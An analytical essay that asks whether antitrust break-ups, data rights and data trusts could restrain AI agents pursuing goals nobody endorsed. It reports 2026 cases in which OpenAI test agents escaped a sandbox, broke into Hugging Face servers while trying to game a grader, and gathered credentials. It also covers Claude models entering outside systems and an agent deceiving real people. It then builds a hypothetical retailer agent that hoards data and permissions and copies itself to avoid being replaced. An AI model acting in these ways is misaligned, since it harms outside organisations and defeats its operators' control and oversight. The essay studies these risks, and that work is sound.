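# Would antitrust, data rights and data trusts restrain AI agents that pursue goals nobody endorsed?

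## The remedies, and AI agents whose goals nobody endorsed

Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism are two critical accounts of companies that make money from data about people. The scholars who wrote them, and campaigners who share their diagnosis, have proposed splitting up the big platforms, banning some of the markets they sell into, giving people rights over their data, and letting groups of people manage those rights together. They designed these remedies for firms that profit from what their algorithms do, but firms do not always profit from what AI agents do. An agent is a program built on an AI model that works through a task by itself, for example by sending messages, changing records or running code. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations, and nobody had made any money from it. The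 remedies act on different things, so whether they would restrain an agent of that kind has to be considered separately for each one.

### Surveillance capitalism and data colonialism

Shoshana Zuboff's Guardian essay *It's not that we've failed to rein in Facebook and Google* (2019) describes surveillance capitalism as an "economic logic" that begins by claiming private human experience as free raw material. Devices and websites turn a walk in the park, a hunt for a parking space or a conversation over breakfast into data. A company uses some of that data to improve its service. It uses the rest to predict what people will do, and sells the predictions to other businesses. Google did this first with targeted advertising, selling the likelihood that a given person will click. Zuboff describes such markets as trade in human futures. A behavioural futures market is any market, including targeted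 advertising, in which companies sell predictions of what people will do.

Zuboff cites a leaked Facebook document from 2018 that described a system producing more than six million predictions per second, and reports that Google's revenue grew 3,590% between 2000 and 2004. She also argues that sellers who compete on the quality of their predictions end up steering people, since behaviour is easiest to predict when the seller has arranged it.

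In this account, the platforms earn the revenue, their business customers buy the certainty, and the people whose lives supplied the material get a service but learn very little about what happens behind it. In a later book chapter, *Caveat Usor*, Zuboff calls Google a "product of, driving force in, and beneficiary of" the move of the world's information into digital form. She also describes governments competing with companies for dominance over information.

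In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), the media and communication scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias compare the harvesting of data from daily life with the seizure of land, minerals and labour under historical colonialism, and they mean the comparison literally. They grant that the methods and scale differ, but argue that the function is the same, since some people grow rich by taking a resource from others. They call this taking of human life as data "data colonialism". The beneficiaries are what they call the "social quantification sector", all the firms that build the means of extracting profit from life in the form of data. As under the old empires, the gains are concentrated in a few places.

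The two accounts disagree about how far a remedy has to go. Zuboff describes a "rogue capitalism" that legislators have never seriously tried to restrain, and expects that they can end it, much as they ended the abuses of America's Gilded Age. Couldry and Mejias see a pattern of appropriation about five centuries old, which a few good statutes would leave mostly in place.

### What the critics propose

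Between them, the critics and their allies have proposed five kinds of remedy.

- Break-up: a court or a legislature splits a dominant platform into separate companies, so that none of them is strong enough to dictate terms to users or keep rivals out.
- A ban on behavioural futures markets: legislators outlaw the sale of predictions about people, and with the revenue gone the companies lose their reason for collecting so much data.
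- Data ownership: each person holds something like a property right over data about them, so that a company has to ask, pay or stop.
- Collective data trusts: many people place their data, or their rights over it, with trustees who owe them loyalty and who can bargain or refuse on behalf of everyone.
- Organised refusal: people withhold their data and their custom together, as workers withhold labour in a strike.

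No single critic proposes all of this, and the critics disagree about parts of it. Zuboff wants the ban, a prohibition on secretly taking people's experience, laws that favour companies willing to do business differently, and legal protection for new forms of collective action, modelled on the right to organise and strike. She considers antitrust and privacy law necessary but inadequate, and data ownership a mistake, because people who owned the data they handed over would still not own the predictions a company makes from it.

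Couldry and Mejias put less weight on any single law. In *Data Grab* (2024) they describe resistance as work within the system, against it and beyond it. Within the system, people press for regulation and employees organise inside technology firms. Against it, people protest, boycott and decline to hand over data. Beyond it, communities use data for purposes they have chosen, away from the commercial platforms. Their earlier book had already argued that people should above all reject the belief that continuous data collection is natural and inevitable. The programme is more political than legal, since it identifies who should organise and against whom but leaves most of the drafting of laws to others.

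All of these proposals assume that a company collects data and predicts and steers people's behavior because doing so is profitable, and that it will do something else if it loses the profit, the data or its dominant position. That assumption was reasonable when the proposals' supporters made it.

### Goals nobody endorsed

An unendorsed goal is an aim that an AI system pursues, or a means it adopts, that its developer, operator and user have not approved and would reject if they knew of it. The developer builds the model, the operator runs it in a business or service, and the user gives it work to do. The definition excludes ordinary misuse, such as a fraudster telling an agent to defraud people, because the fraudster has endorsed the goal. A goal also stops being unendorsed when a company discovers its agent doing something shabby and leaves it running because the conduct is profitable.

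The definition covers two cases that are easy to confuse. An agent may pursue a goal that nobody gave it (an unwanted aim), or it may pursue its assigned goal by a method that the person who assigned it would have forbidden (an unwanted means). A developer who finds an unwanted means can block that method, state the task's limits more clearly, or stop setting tasks that have no honest solution. None of these fixes would reliably cure an unwanted aim, since the agent may simply find another way to pursue it.

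Liability also requires distinguishing beneficiaries from answerable parties. A beneficiary is a person or organisation that gains from what a system does. An answerable party is a person or organisation the law can order to act or pay, whether or not it gains. In Zuboff's account of Google, the same company is both, which makes it easy to forget that they are often different. If an employer's driver knocks down a cyclist on a delivery, the employer gains nothing from the collision but may have to pay for it. A rival shop that picks up the employer's customers the following week has gained from the collision but owes nobody anything.

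### The test incidents of 2026

According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It said that it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to have no internet access, and the models had escaped.

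Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

OpenAI itself seems to have gained nothing from the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it largely to agents trying to cheat on a very hard test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they carried on, in many cases for days, because they had concluded that the grader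 would also check how they had found it. The grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores. Meanwhile, OpenAI paused some training, put its largest planned run on hold and moved staff to security work, "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

These were mostly unwanted means to a wanted aim, since OpenAI had asked for solutions to the test. But OpenAI also found that some agents stopped their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials that might be useful to the group, and that agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it had "diverged" from its original exercise. An unwanted aim seems to have grown out of an unwanted means within days. Other agents noticed and declined to take part.

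OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which a Claude model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. The models had been instructed to break into a fictional target and told that they had no internet connection, but they did have one because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, its actions affected 15 outside computers. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

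Anthropic first judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software set up around a model for a test. It reasoned that the models had done what the exercise asked while wrongly believing that everything they met was part of it, and it saw no sign of a model with a goal of its own. People usually quote this reading, but Anthropic has since moved away from it. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, still describes an operational failure but adds two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a readiness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

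In September Anthropic went further in a longer assessment, which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It now thought that the models had been biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were not, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed. The experiments behind this view are fairly persuasive. Researchers re-ran one of the models from points inside the original record, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the setting was real. The model mentioned possible harm more readily but acted much as before, and stopped only when given unambiguous proof. Anthropic still found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four cases, which makes them clear examples of models pursuing an assigned task by unwanted means.

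On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described an agent running on an Anthropic model that had deceived real people outside its test, and OpenAI reported two further incidents of its own (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

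### Who answered for it

Nobody could arrest the agents, and nobody had made a profit that a court could take away. The people harmed and the officials acting for the public went to the companies instead.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. He still asked the company for the agents' records and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, as Ticong (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*. In August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI, following a letter from a coalition of states. On 29 September a nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California. Lotz (2026) quotes the suit's central claim in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*: "OpenAI is responsible for the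 conduct of its agents." The group is asking for an injunction, a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission or cause anyone else to do so.

A California law signed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own, so OpenAI cannot use that defence in that case even though nobody there wanted the break-in. The plaintiffs still have to connect the conduct to people, and they allege that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in "willful blindness". If a court rejected that allegation, the plaintiffs would have to rely on their broader claim that running tests in this way is an unfair business practice.

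California itself sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants an injunction, repayment of what others lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each episode as one violation, which is only one way of counting, the penalties would total about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The injunction matters much more. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly, informed the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

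Both complaints give a reason to doubt that OpenAI gained nothing. Bonta blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of leaving outsiders to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. On this view, the company profited by testing quickly and saving on precautions. The objection has some merit. A firm can gain from carelessness without gaining from any particular accident, and a large enough penalty can cancel the saving. But the penalty would work by making the firm take more care. The agents were after a test score, and no change in OpenAI's finances would have altered what they did that week.

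In Europe the matter falls under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, as Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later the Commission's powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect. The Commission counts loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules cover, according to a July report in Fortune (2026). On 1 September it said it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, which can precede a formal investigation, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the break-ins, including whether the break-ins had hit any organisation based in the EU.

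By early December, the Commission had publicly said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that statement, along with a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Lawyers have doubted that the Act reaches that far, a dispute that *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) both covered in October. So even when it is known exactly which company ran an agent,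 and a regulator is willing to act, it can be unclear whether the company is answerable under the statute.

### A retailer's agent in three versions

The critics' remedies concern shops, platforms and advertisers, but the 2026 incidents happened in laboratories. An invented case closer to ordinary business makes the remedies easier to compare.

An online furniture retailer has a customer-service agent that answers questions, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. The retailer rents the agent's model from a developer, and the agent runs on a separate cloud provider's servers. In spring the retailer decides to switch to a newer model by the summer, and the agent comes across the plan in the internal messages it processes. To avoid being replaced, over the following weeks the agent copies customer records into storage that nothing else uses, and it keeps account permissions that it should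 have given up after each task, until switching it off would lock the staff out of half their customers' accounts.

The retailer is left at risk of a data breach. The developer gains nothing, because it would have supplied the replacement at the same rent. Only the cloud provider makes money, a few euros a month for extra storage. It would be hard to tell from the agent's records whether staying in place is its aim or a means to the wanted aim of serving customers, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the agent's own explanation would not settle it. Either way, the goal is unendorsed, because the retailer, the developer and the customers would all reject it.

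The case comes in three versions. In the mildest, the hoarding agent is inside a firm, meaning its operator can still switch it off. Somebody at the retailer questions the storage bill, an administrator withdraws the agent's permissions, and the staff spend a weekend restoring accounts.

In a worse version, the agent is out of control. It has used its hoarded access to start copies of itself under accounts that the retailer does not administer, so the retailer's off switch stops only the copy that the retailer knows about. Everyone can see whose agent it was, and a court can order the retailer to pay, but the retailer cannot obey an order to stop the agent. The developer and the cloud provider might be able to stop the copies, if they can tell the copies' accounts apart from those of other customers.

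In the last version, the agent is ownerless, meaning nobody can trace it to any person or company. The copies have stopped using the rented service and run on stolen weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who has them run it. Accounts in invented names pay for the computers. Customers whose records leak can see that something has gone wrong, but they have nobody to sue.

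OpenAI's agents belonged to the mildest version, at least in the Hugging Face case, because the company could stop the test runs and began doing so on 19 July. But this ability helps little if the operator does not realise it should stop an agent. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet against the rules. For the five days between the two companies' announcements, the public faced what looked like an agent with no owner, and so did Hugging Face, as far as anyone has said.

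### Gain, duty, supply and number

Any remedy for these cases has to act on gain, duty, supply or number. Gain is someone's profit from the conduct, and duty is the obligations of an answerable party. Supply is whatever the agent needs to work, such as a model, computing power, permissions or data. Number is how many separate systems there are.

Zuboff's call to "interrupt and outlaw surveillance capitalism's data supplies and revenue flows" targets both supply and gain. Data trusts and organised refusal work mainly on supply, as does data ownership, though ownership also needs a company with a duty to respect the owner's wishes. Breaking up companies changes how many there are, in the hope of shrinking monopoly profits. The California lawsuits and the AI Act rely on duty.

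These remedies would work unevenly against the retailer's agent. There is hardly any gain to remove, apart from the few euros the cloud provider earns. A duty on the retailer helps for as long as the retailer can still switch the agent off. After that, the duty can compensate the victims but cannot end the hoarding, and once nobody can trace the agent, nobody can be held to the duty. Cutting off supply looks more promising, because every version of the agent has to run on somebody's computers. But the critics wanted to cut off the personal data that feeds predictions, and the retailer's agent could run without any of it, though it would have less to hoard. Increasing the number of firms by splitting the retailer in two would produce two furniture shops that rent the same model, each with a customer-service agent that might do the same thing when it was due to be replaced.

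## Breaking up companies: the two Google rulings

In the past fifteen months, two American judges have declined to break up Google, the company at the centre of Zuboff's account, after finding that it had broken antitrust law, which protects competition. A break-up is evidently hard to obtain even against a proven monopolist. Whether it would help with an agent like the furniture retailer's depends on what a break-up is meant to do, and its supporters give two different answers.

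### The case for smaller companies

In *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), a reply to Zuboff, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow argues that she believes too much of what the platforms tell their advertisers. In his view, targeted advertising mostly finds people who were already likely to buy, and its power to change minds is modest and wears off. He thinks Google's real power comes from its dominance. If nearly everybody uses one search engine, its ranking determines what people read about a subject, even if the company has no special insight into its users. Doctorow blames American enforcers for letting big companies buy their rivals for decades. Monopoly profits then paid for lobbying against privacy laws, and users who disliked the surveillance had nowhere better to go.

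He would therefore block mergers, break up the giants and protect anyone who builds products that connect to theirs. He is wary of the usual alternative, requiring platforms to police what happens on them, because only a giant can afford to comply.

Zuboff argues that the harm comes from what companies do with predictions, and that a smaller company in the same business would do the same thing, while Doctorow attributes much of the harm to size. Doctorow's argument is more likely to apply to agents with goals nobody endorsed. Such an agent is not pursuing advertising revenue, but the damage it can do depends partly on how much its operator lets it access.

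The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply the same tradition to AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They describe AI as a stack of industries, with chips at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications. A handful of companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them operate in several layers at once. They borrow their tools from the regulation of railways, banks and telephone networks, including structural separation, a rule that a company in one layer may not own a business in another. A legislature can impose such a rule in advance, but a court can split a company only after somebody has proved that it broke the law. The Google cases show that a judge may require much more than that proof.

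### Chrome

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal court in Washington, found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search by arranging to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government asked him for a structural remedy, meaning an order that splits a company up. It wanted Google to sell its browser, Chrome, and possibly its phone operating system, Android. Mehta refused both on 2 September 2025. He found that the plaintiffs had "overreached" in seeking the sale of assets that Google "did not use to effect any illegal restraints", according to MediaPost's *Google Barred From Exclusive Distribution, Must Share Data*.

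He ordered behavioural remedies instead, which leave a company whole but change its conduct. For six years Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini AI app. According to Digiday, it must also give qualified competitors some access to its search index and its data on how users interact with results, and supply them with search results and text advertisements on ordinary commercial terms. A committee of five, with expertise in AI, economics and privacy, monitors compliance. Google may still pay phone makers to feature its search engine, as long as the payments do not enforce exclusivity. Such remedies seem to need a lot of drafting, since the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the terms of the judgment, from December, runs to 95 pages.

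Both sides appealed. Google wants the whole finding against it thrown out (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). The government argues that Mehta made "one legal error" by refusing to ban payments for default placement (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). This suggests it has stopped seeking a sale of Chrome. The states object that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument when the Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October. Both sides have asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

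### The ad exchange

The second case concerned the technology used to sell advertisements on other companies' websites. When a page loads, software called a publisher ad server chooses which advertisement fills each space, and an ad exchange runs an auction among the advertisers who want the space. The exchange is a behavioural futures market in Zuboff's sense. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX.

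In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products together. Google had 91% of the ad-server market, according to the advertising trade site PPC Land (2026). The government wanted Google to sell AdX within twelve months and publish the code for DFP's final auction decision. It also wanted Google to sell the rest of DFP if competition had not returned after three years.

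Brinkema rejected all three requests on 2 September 2026, exactly a year after Mehta's ruling, in a two-page order (PPC Land, 2026). Her reasons stayed under seal for two weeks. She wrote that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed" (TechSpot, *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*) and that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle the business. She granted that AI had so far changed advertising less than it had changed search.

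*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) is the fullest critical account of the ruling. Brinkema held that a sale would be too complex, that rules on data and interoperability would achieve the same result, and that courts do not order divestiture in tying cases. She also criticised the government for not securing a buyer. Montoya rightly finds this criticism odd, since interested companies had testified and no sensible buyer commits to a business of that size before inspecting it. Brinkema also declined to treat a break-up as a way to ensure that Google would have no incentive to break the law again.

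The remedies she did order rely heavily on interoperability, a duty to let outside products work with a platform on the same terms as its own. AdX must send its bids in real time to rival ad servers, and both products must connect to Prebid, an open-source system that publishers use to collect bids. Google's advertiser tool may not favour Google's own exchange unless that serves goals the advertiser has set. A monitor will check compliance for six years. The government had asked for ten years, according to PPC Land, or fifteen, according to Montoya. Google itself proposed much of the package.

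The Department of Justice (2026) presented the outcome as a victory, noting that Google's executives kept offering new concessions on the witness stand and that Brinkema had rejected Google's argument that ending a monopoly is not a proper aim for a remedy. The department has also left itself room to appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The parties had until 2 October to submit a joint draft of the final judgment, and no outlet seems to have reported since that Brinkema has entered one. Google has said it will appeal the finding that it broke the law.

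The European Commission could still reach a different result. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over much the same conduct. It concluded that behavioural remedies would not be enough, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices while keeping their effects. US enforcers have now lost all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

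### The argument from incentives

In its brief after the ad-tech trial, the Department of Justice argued for a sale mainly because rules of conduct would require Google "to act contrary to its economic incentives" and would leave judges and officials supervising the company as "ad tech bureaucrats". A company that profits from disobeying an order will keep looking for ways around it, and the only lasting remedy is to take away the part of the business that makes disobedience profitable. Montoya likewise complains that Google has replaced each discredited tactic with a new one.

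This is a good argument against Google, but it has almost no force against the furniture retailer, which has no hostile incentive for a judge to remove. The retailer would willingly obey an order to stop its agent hoarding customer records. Its problem is that it did not know about the hoarding and, in the worse versions of the case, cannot stop it.

The agent itself looks more like Google as the government's brief describes it, because an agent with an unwanted aim may also find a new route each time somebody blocks the old one. But selling a business does not change the software that comes with it. If a court made the retailer sell its customer-service department, the buyer would get the hoarding agent too.

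A more basic legal obstacle is that antitrust courts break up only companies that have violated antitrust law, and a furniture shop whose agent stockpiles addresses has not monopolised anything. Even a dominant AI developer would have a strong defence if judges followed Mehta, who asked whether Google had used the asset in question to commit the violation. The remaining route is legislation of the kind Narechania and Sitaraman propose. If a legislature passed it, or a future court ordered a breakup anyway, three benefits seem possible: less money and data behind each agent, an independent company with the power to cut an agent off, and a greater variety of systems.

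### Less money and data behind each agent

Splitting the retailer into two regional shops would limit each shop's agent to half the customers, so it could hoard only half the records and lock the staff out of half as many accounts. This would reduce the harm, but an administrator could do the same in an afternoon by narrowing the agent's permissions. The split would also leave each agent as capable as the original, because its abilities come from the rented model.

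Splitting the developer might reduce those abilities. Training a leading model is very expensive, and two companies with half the money each might produce weaker ones. A weaker agent might have tried to copy itself into outside accounts and failed. The effect would last only until one of the new companies raised more capital, which may not take long in the present market.

Smaller companies also have less to spend on precautions. OpenAI could afford to pause training after the Hugging Face break-in. A company with forty employees and six months of cash might not survive such a pause, so it would have a strong reason not to look too closely at what its agents were doing.

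Doctorow's point about lobbying is perhaps the better reason to expect break-ups to help. If smaller companies have less political influence, legislators may find it easier to impose legal duties on them. Such duties are a separate remedy, and they bind an operator that can still switch its agent off.

### A cloud provider that can cut the agent off

Under a rule separating cloud companies from model developers, one company would develop a model and another would be able to shut off the computers it runs on. Google currently trains its own models and rents out servers, and Microsoft and Amazon, which run the other two big American clouds, have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

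The retailer already gets its model and its servers from different companies. If a single company supplied both, it would have reasons to act slowly when copies of the agent started appearing under unfamiliar accounts. Each copy would bring in fees for model use as well as storage, and announcing that its model behaves this way would hurt sales to other customers. An independent cloud provider would lose only a few euros in storage fees, so it should be readier to close the accounts, at least if somebody tells it which ones.

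But the single company would find those accounts more easily, because it could match the model's records against the servers'. Two separate companies would have to exchange customer information, which their contracts and privacy law may restrict. So separation gives a stronger motive for cutting an agent off but leaves less information for doing it.

The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides of this trade-off. An outside company told the public about it first, although one of OpenAI's own teams had seen a warning sign weeks earlier, which favours independence. But the outside company could not tell whose agent it was, and as a victim defending its own systems, it had a much stronger reason to act than a supplier would have.

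An ownerless agent no longer uses the developer's service, so only the owners of the computers can stop it. An integrated cloud company could also stop it, so the separation adds little. Splitting up the cloud companies could make matters worse, because each additional provider gives an agent another place to rent a machine under an invented name.

Brinkema's view that rules can substitute for a sale seems more persuasive here than in her own case. A cloud provider has little to gain by disobeying an order to close a rogue agent's accounts, so requiring it to act on verified requests would probably secure most of the benefit of separation without the need to find a buyer.

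### More systems, similar mistakes

The remaining argument for breakups is that more companies would mean more kinds of AI system, so a fault in one would not be a fault in all. If every shop rents the same model, and that model tends to hoard when it is due for replacement, every shop has the problem at once. More companies would help only if their systems fail in different ways.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested this with trading decisions. They gave seven language models 64 invented market scenarios, which varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the opinions of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, then removed the part of its trading that the price gap explained. This left the model's own quirks, such as a habit of following trends. They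 then measured how closely these quirks matched in each of the 21 possible pairs of models.

The higher the average capability of a pair of models, the more strongly their quirks correlated. Average capability predicted the correlation whether the researchers measured it by people's votes in head-to-head comparisons (p = 0.001) or by scores on a hard knowledge and reasoning test (p < 0.001), and it accounted for roughly half of the variation between pairs. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and p = 0.28 on the two measures). Ross and colleagues conclude that two strong models from different companies have more similar quirks than two weak models from one company.

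Their formula shows why that matters. Let σ² be the variance of one model's quirks, ρ the average correlation between models and N the number of models. The variance of the group's average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as more models join, because independent quirks cancel out, but the second does not. In the experiment, a single model's variance was 0.021 and the second part was 0.010, so ρ was a little under one half. On those figures, going from one model to two removes about a quarter of the variance and going to ten removes a little under half, but the 0.010 would remain however many companies were added.

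The finding about companies is weaker than it looks, though. The paper lists eight models for the experiment, two from each of four companies. If the seven it tested came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, and three pairs can hardly reveal an effect unless it is very large. By contrast, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that models from the same company do make more similar errors. They also found that larger and more accurate models have highly correlated errors even when they come from different companies. So capable models probably do resemble one another, but it is too early to say that changing supplier makes no difference.

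Ross and colleagues also simulated markets where an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had decent information, the price stayed closer to the true value as they did more of the trading. Then the researchers gave every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the fair-value signal was 25–30% too high. When the models did all the trading, the price strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with random traders alone. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. Each market used a single model, so the results show what happens when everyone has the same system and the same bad information, not when models from several companies trade together.

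Trading quirks also differ from unendorsed goals, and nobody has shown that models which misjudge an asset in the same way would also hoard customer records in the same way. Still, the experiment makes it unsafe to assume that a second supplier's model would have independent faults. Even if its faults were independent, the retailer's agent and its rivals' agents would do similar work under similar instructions, and all would find messages about their own replacement.

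Truly different systems would make it less likely that every agent fails at once, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose there are ten shops, and each shop's agent has a 5% chance of hoarding. If all ten agents share the same faults, there is a 5% chance that they all hoard at once and a 95% chance that none does. If their faults are independent, the chance that all ten hoard at once is almost zero, but the chance that at least one does rises to 40%. The expected number of hoarding agents is one half in both cases.

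Which is better depends on whether the operators can still switch their agents off. If they can, ten occasional failures are much easier to handle than one general collapse, and variety is worth having. If a single agent that escapes its operator can do lasting damage, then what counts is the chance that any of them does, and variety makes that chance larger. (Whether more sellers make it harder for pricing agents to keep prices high is a separate question, which researchers have tested directly.)

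### A faster race

Opponents of splitting AI companies also worry that more competitors would mean a faster race with less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race mathematically. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus care wins. The less care the winner took, the more likely a disaster. When every team chooses its best response to the others, adding teams can raise the danger, especially if taking risks counts for more than skill. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress.

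The model assumes a single prize for whoever finishes first. That may describe a contest to build the first system of overwhelming power, but it does not fit the market for customer-service agents well. Companies in that market sell to the same shops year after year, and a retailer that has spent a weekend restoring accounts can switch suppliers. Competition may therefore reward some care, but only about faults that customers notice. The victims Anthropic contacted about its models' break-ins had not noticed them.

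The objection is strong against splitting a leading model developer into two rivals, because the halves would start out level and each would know exactly how far the other had got. It doesn't apply to separating a cloud business from a model business, which adds no developer to the race and may slow it if cloud profits no longer pay for training. Nor does it apply to splitting a furniture retailer, which also adds no developer.

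A legal minimum of care could limit the damage, because it would apply to every developer, whether there were two or ten. More developers would cost more to supervise, but the European Commission has already sent questions to over 30 developers.

Rivals can also expose each other's problems. Anthropic looked for break-ins of its own only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to, and a monopolist would have had no such prompt. This is a reason not to want a single developer, though it does not outweigh the case against splitting a leading one.

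### When antitrust law forbids slowing down

If competition makes developers careless, they could agree to slow down, but antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to sell less or sell later is close to the textbook example.

On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety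 work did not need to wait for a waiver.

The subscribers will have to show an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) the Supreme Court held that competitors' parallel behaviour does not by itself support a claim, and several executives' public statements in favour of caution look like parallel behaviour. But enforcers have sometimes treated public statements as signals between competitors, so the claim is not absurd.

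If the companies had made a real agreement, arguing that it was for safety might not protect them. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that such competition led to cheap and dangerous designs. The Court refused to consider this, because a defendant in an antitrust case may not argue that competition itself is the problem. Companies defending an agreement to slow down AI would be making almost exactly that argument.

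Lawyers generally see much more room for agreements that leave each company free to decide what it sells and when. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and warnings about a model's dangerous behaviour are a similar kind of information. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Defense Production Act is a precedent for protection stronger than guidance, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises.

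The developer of the retailer's model could therefore probably tell its rivals that the model hoards access when it is due for replacement, and share the test that revealed this. But if the developers agreed to stop renting out such agents until someone fixed the fault, they would take a serious legal risk, even though the agreement would protect more shops.

A break-up would make this problem worse. A company can withdraw its own product whenever it likes, and the Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are legally incapable of conspiring with each other under the Sherman Act. If a court split one developer into two, a decision to withdraw the hoarding model, which the original company could have made alone, would become an agreement between competitors.

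## Opening platforms to outside agents: Android in Europe and Amazon v. Perplexity

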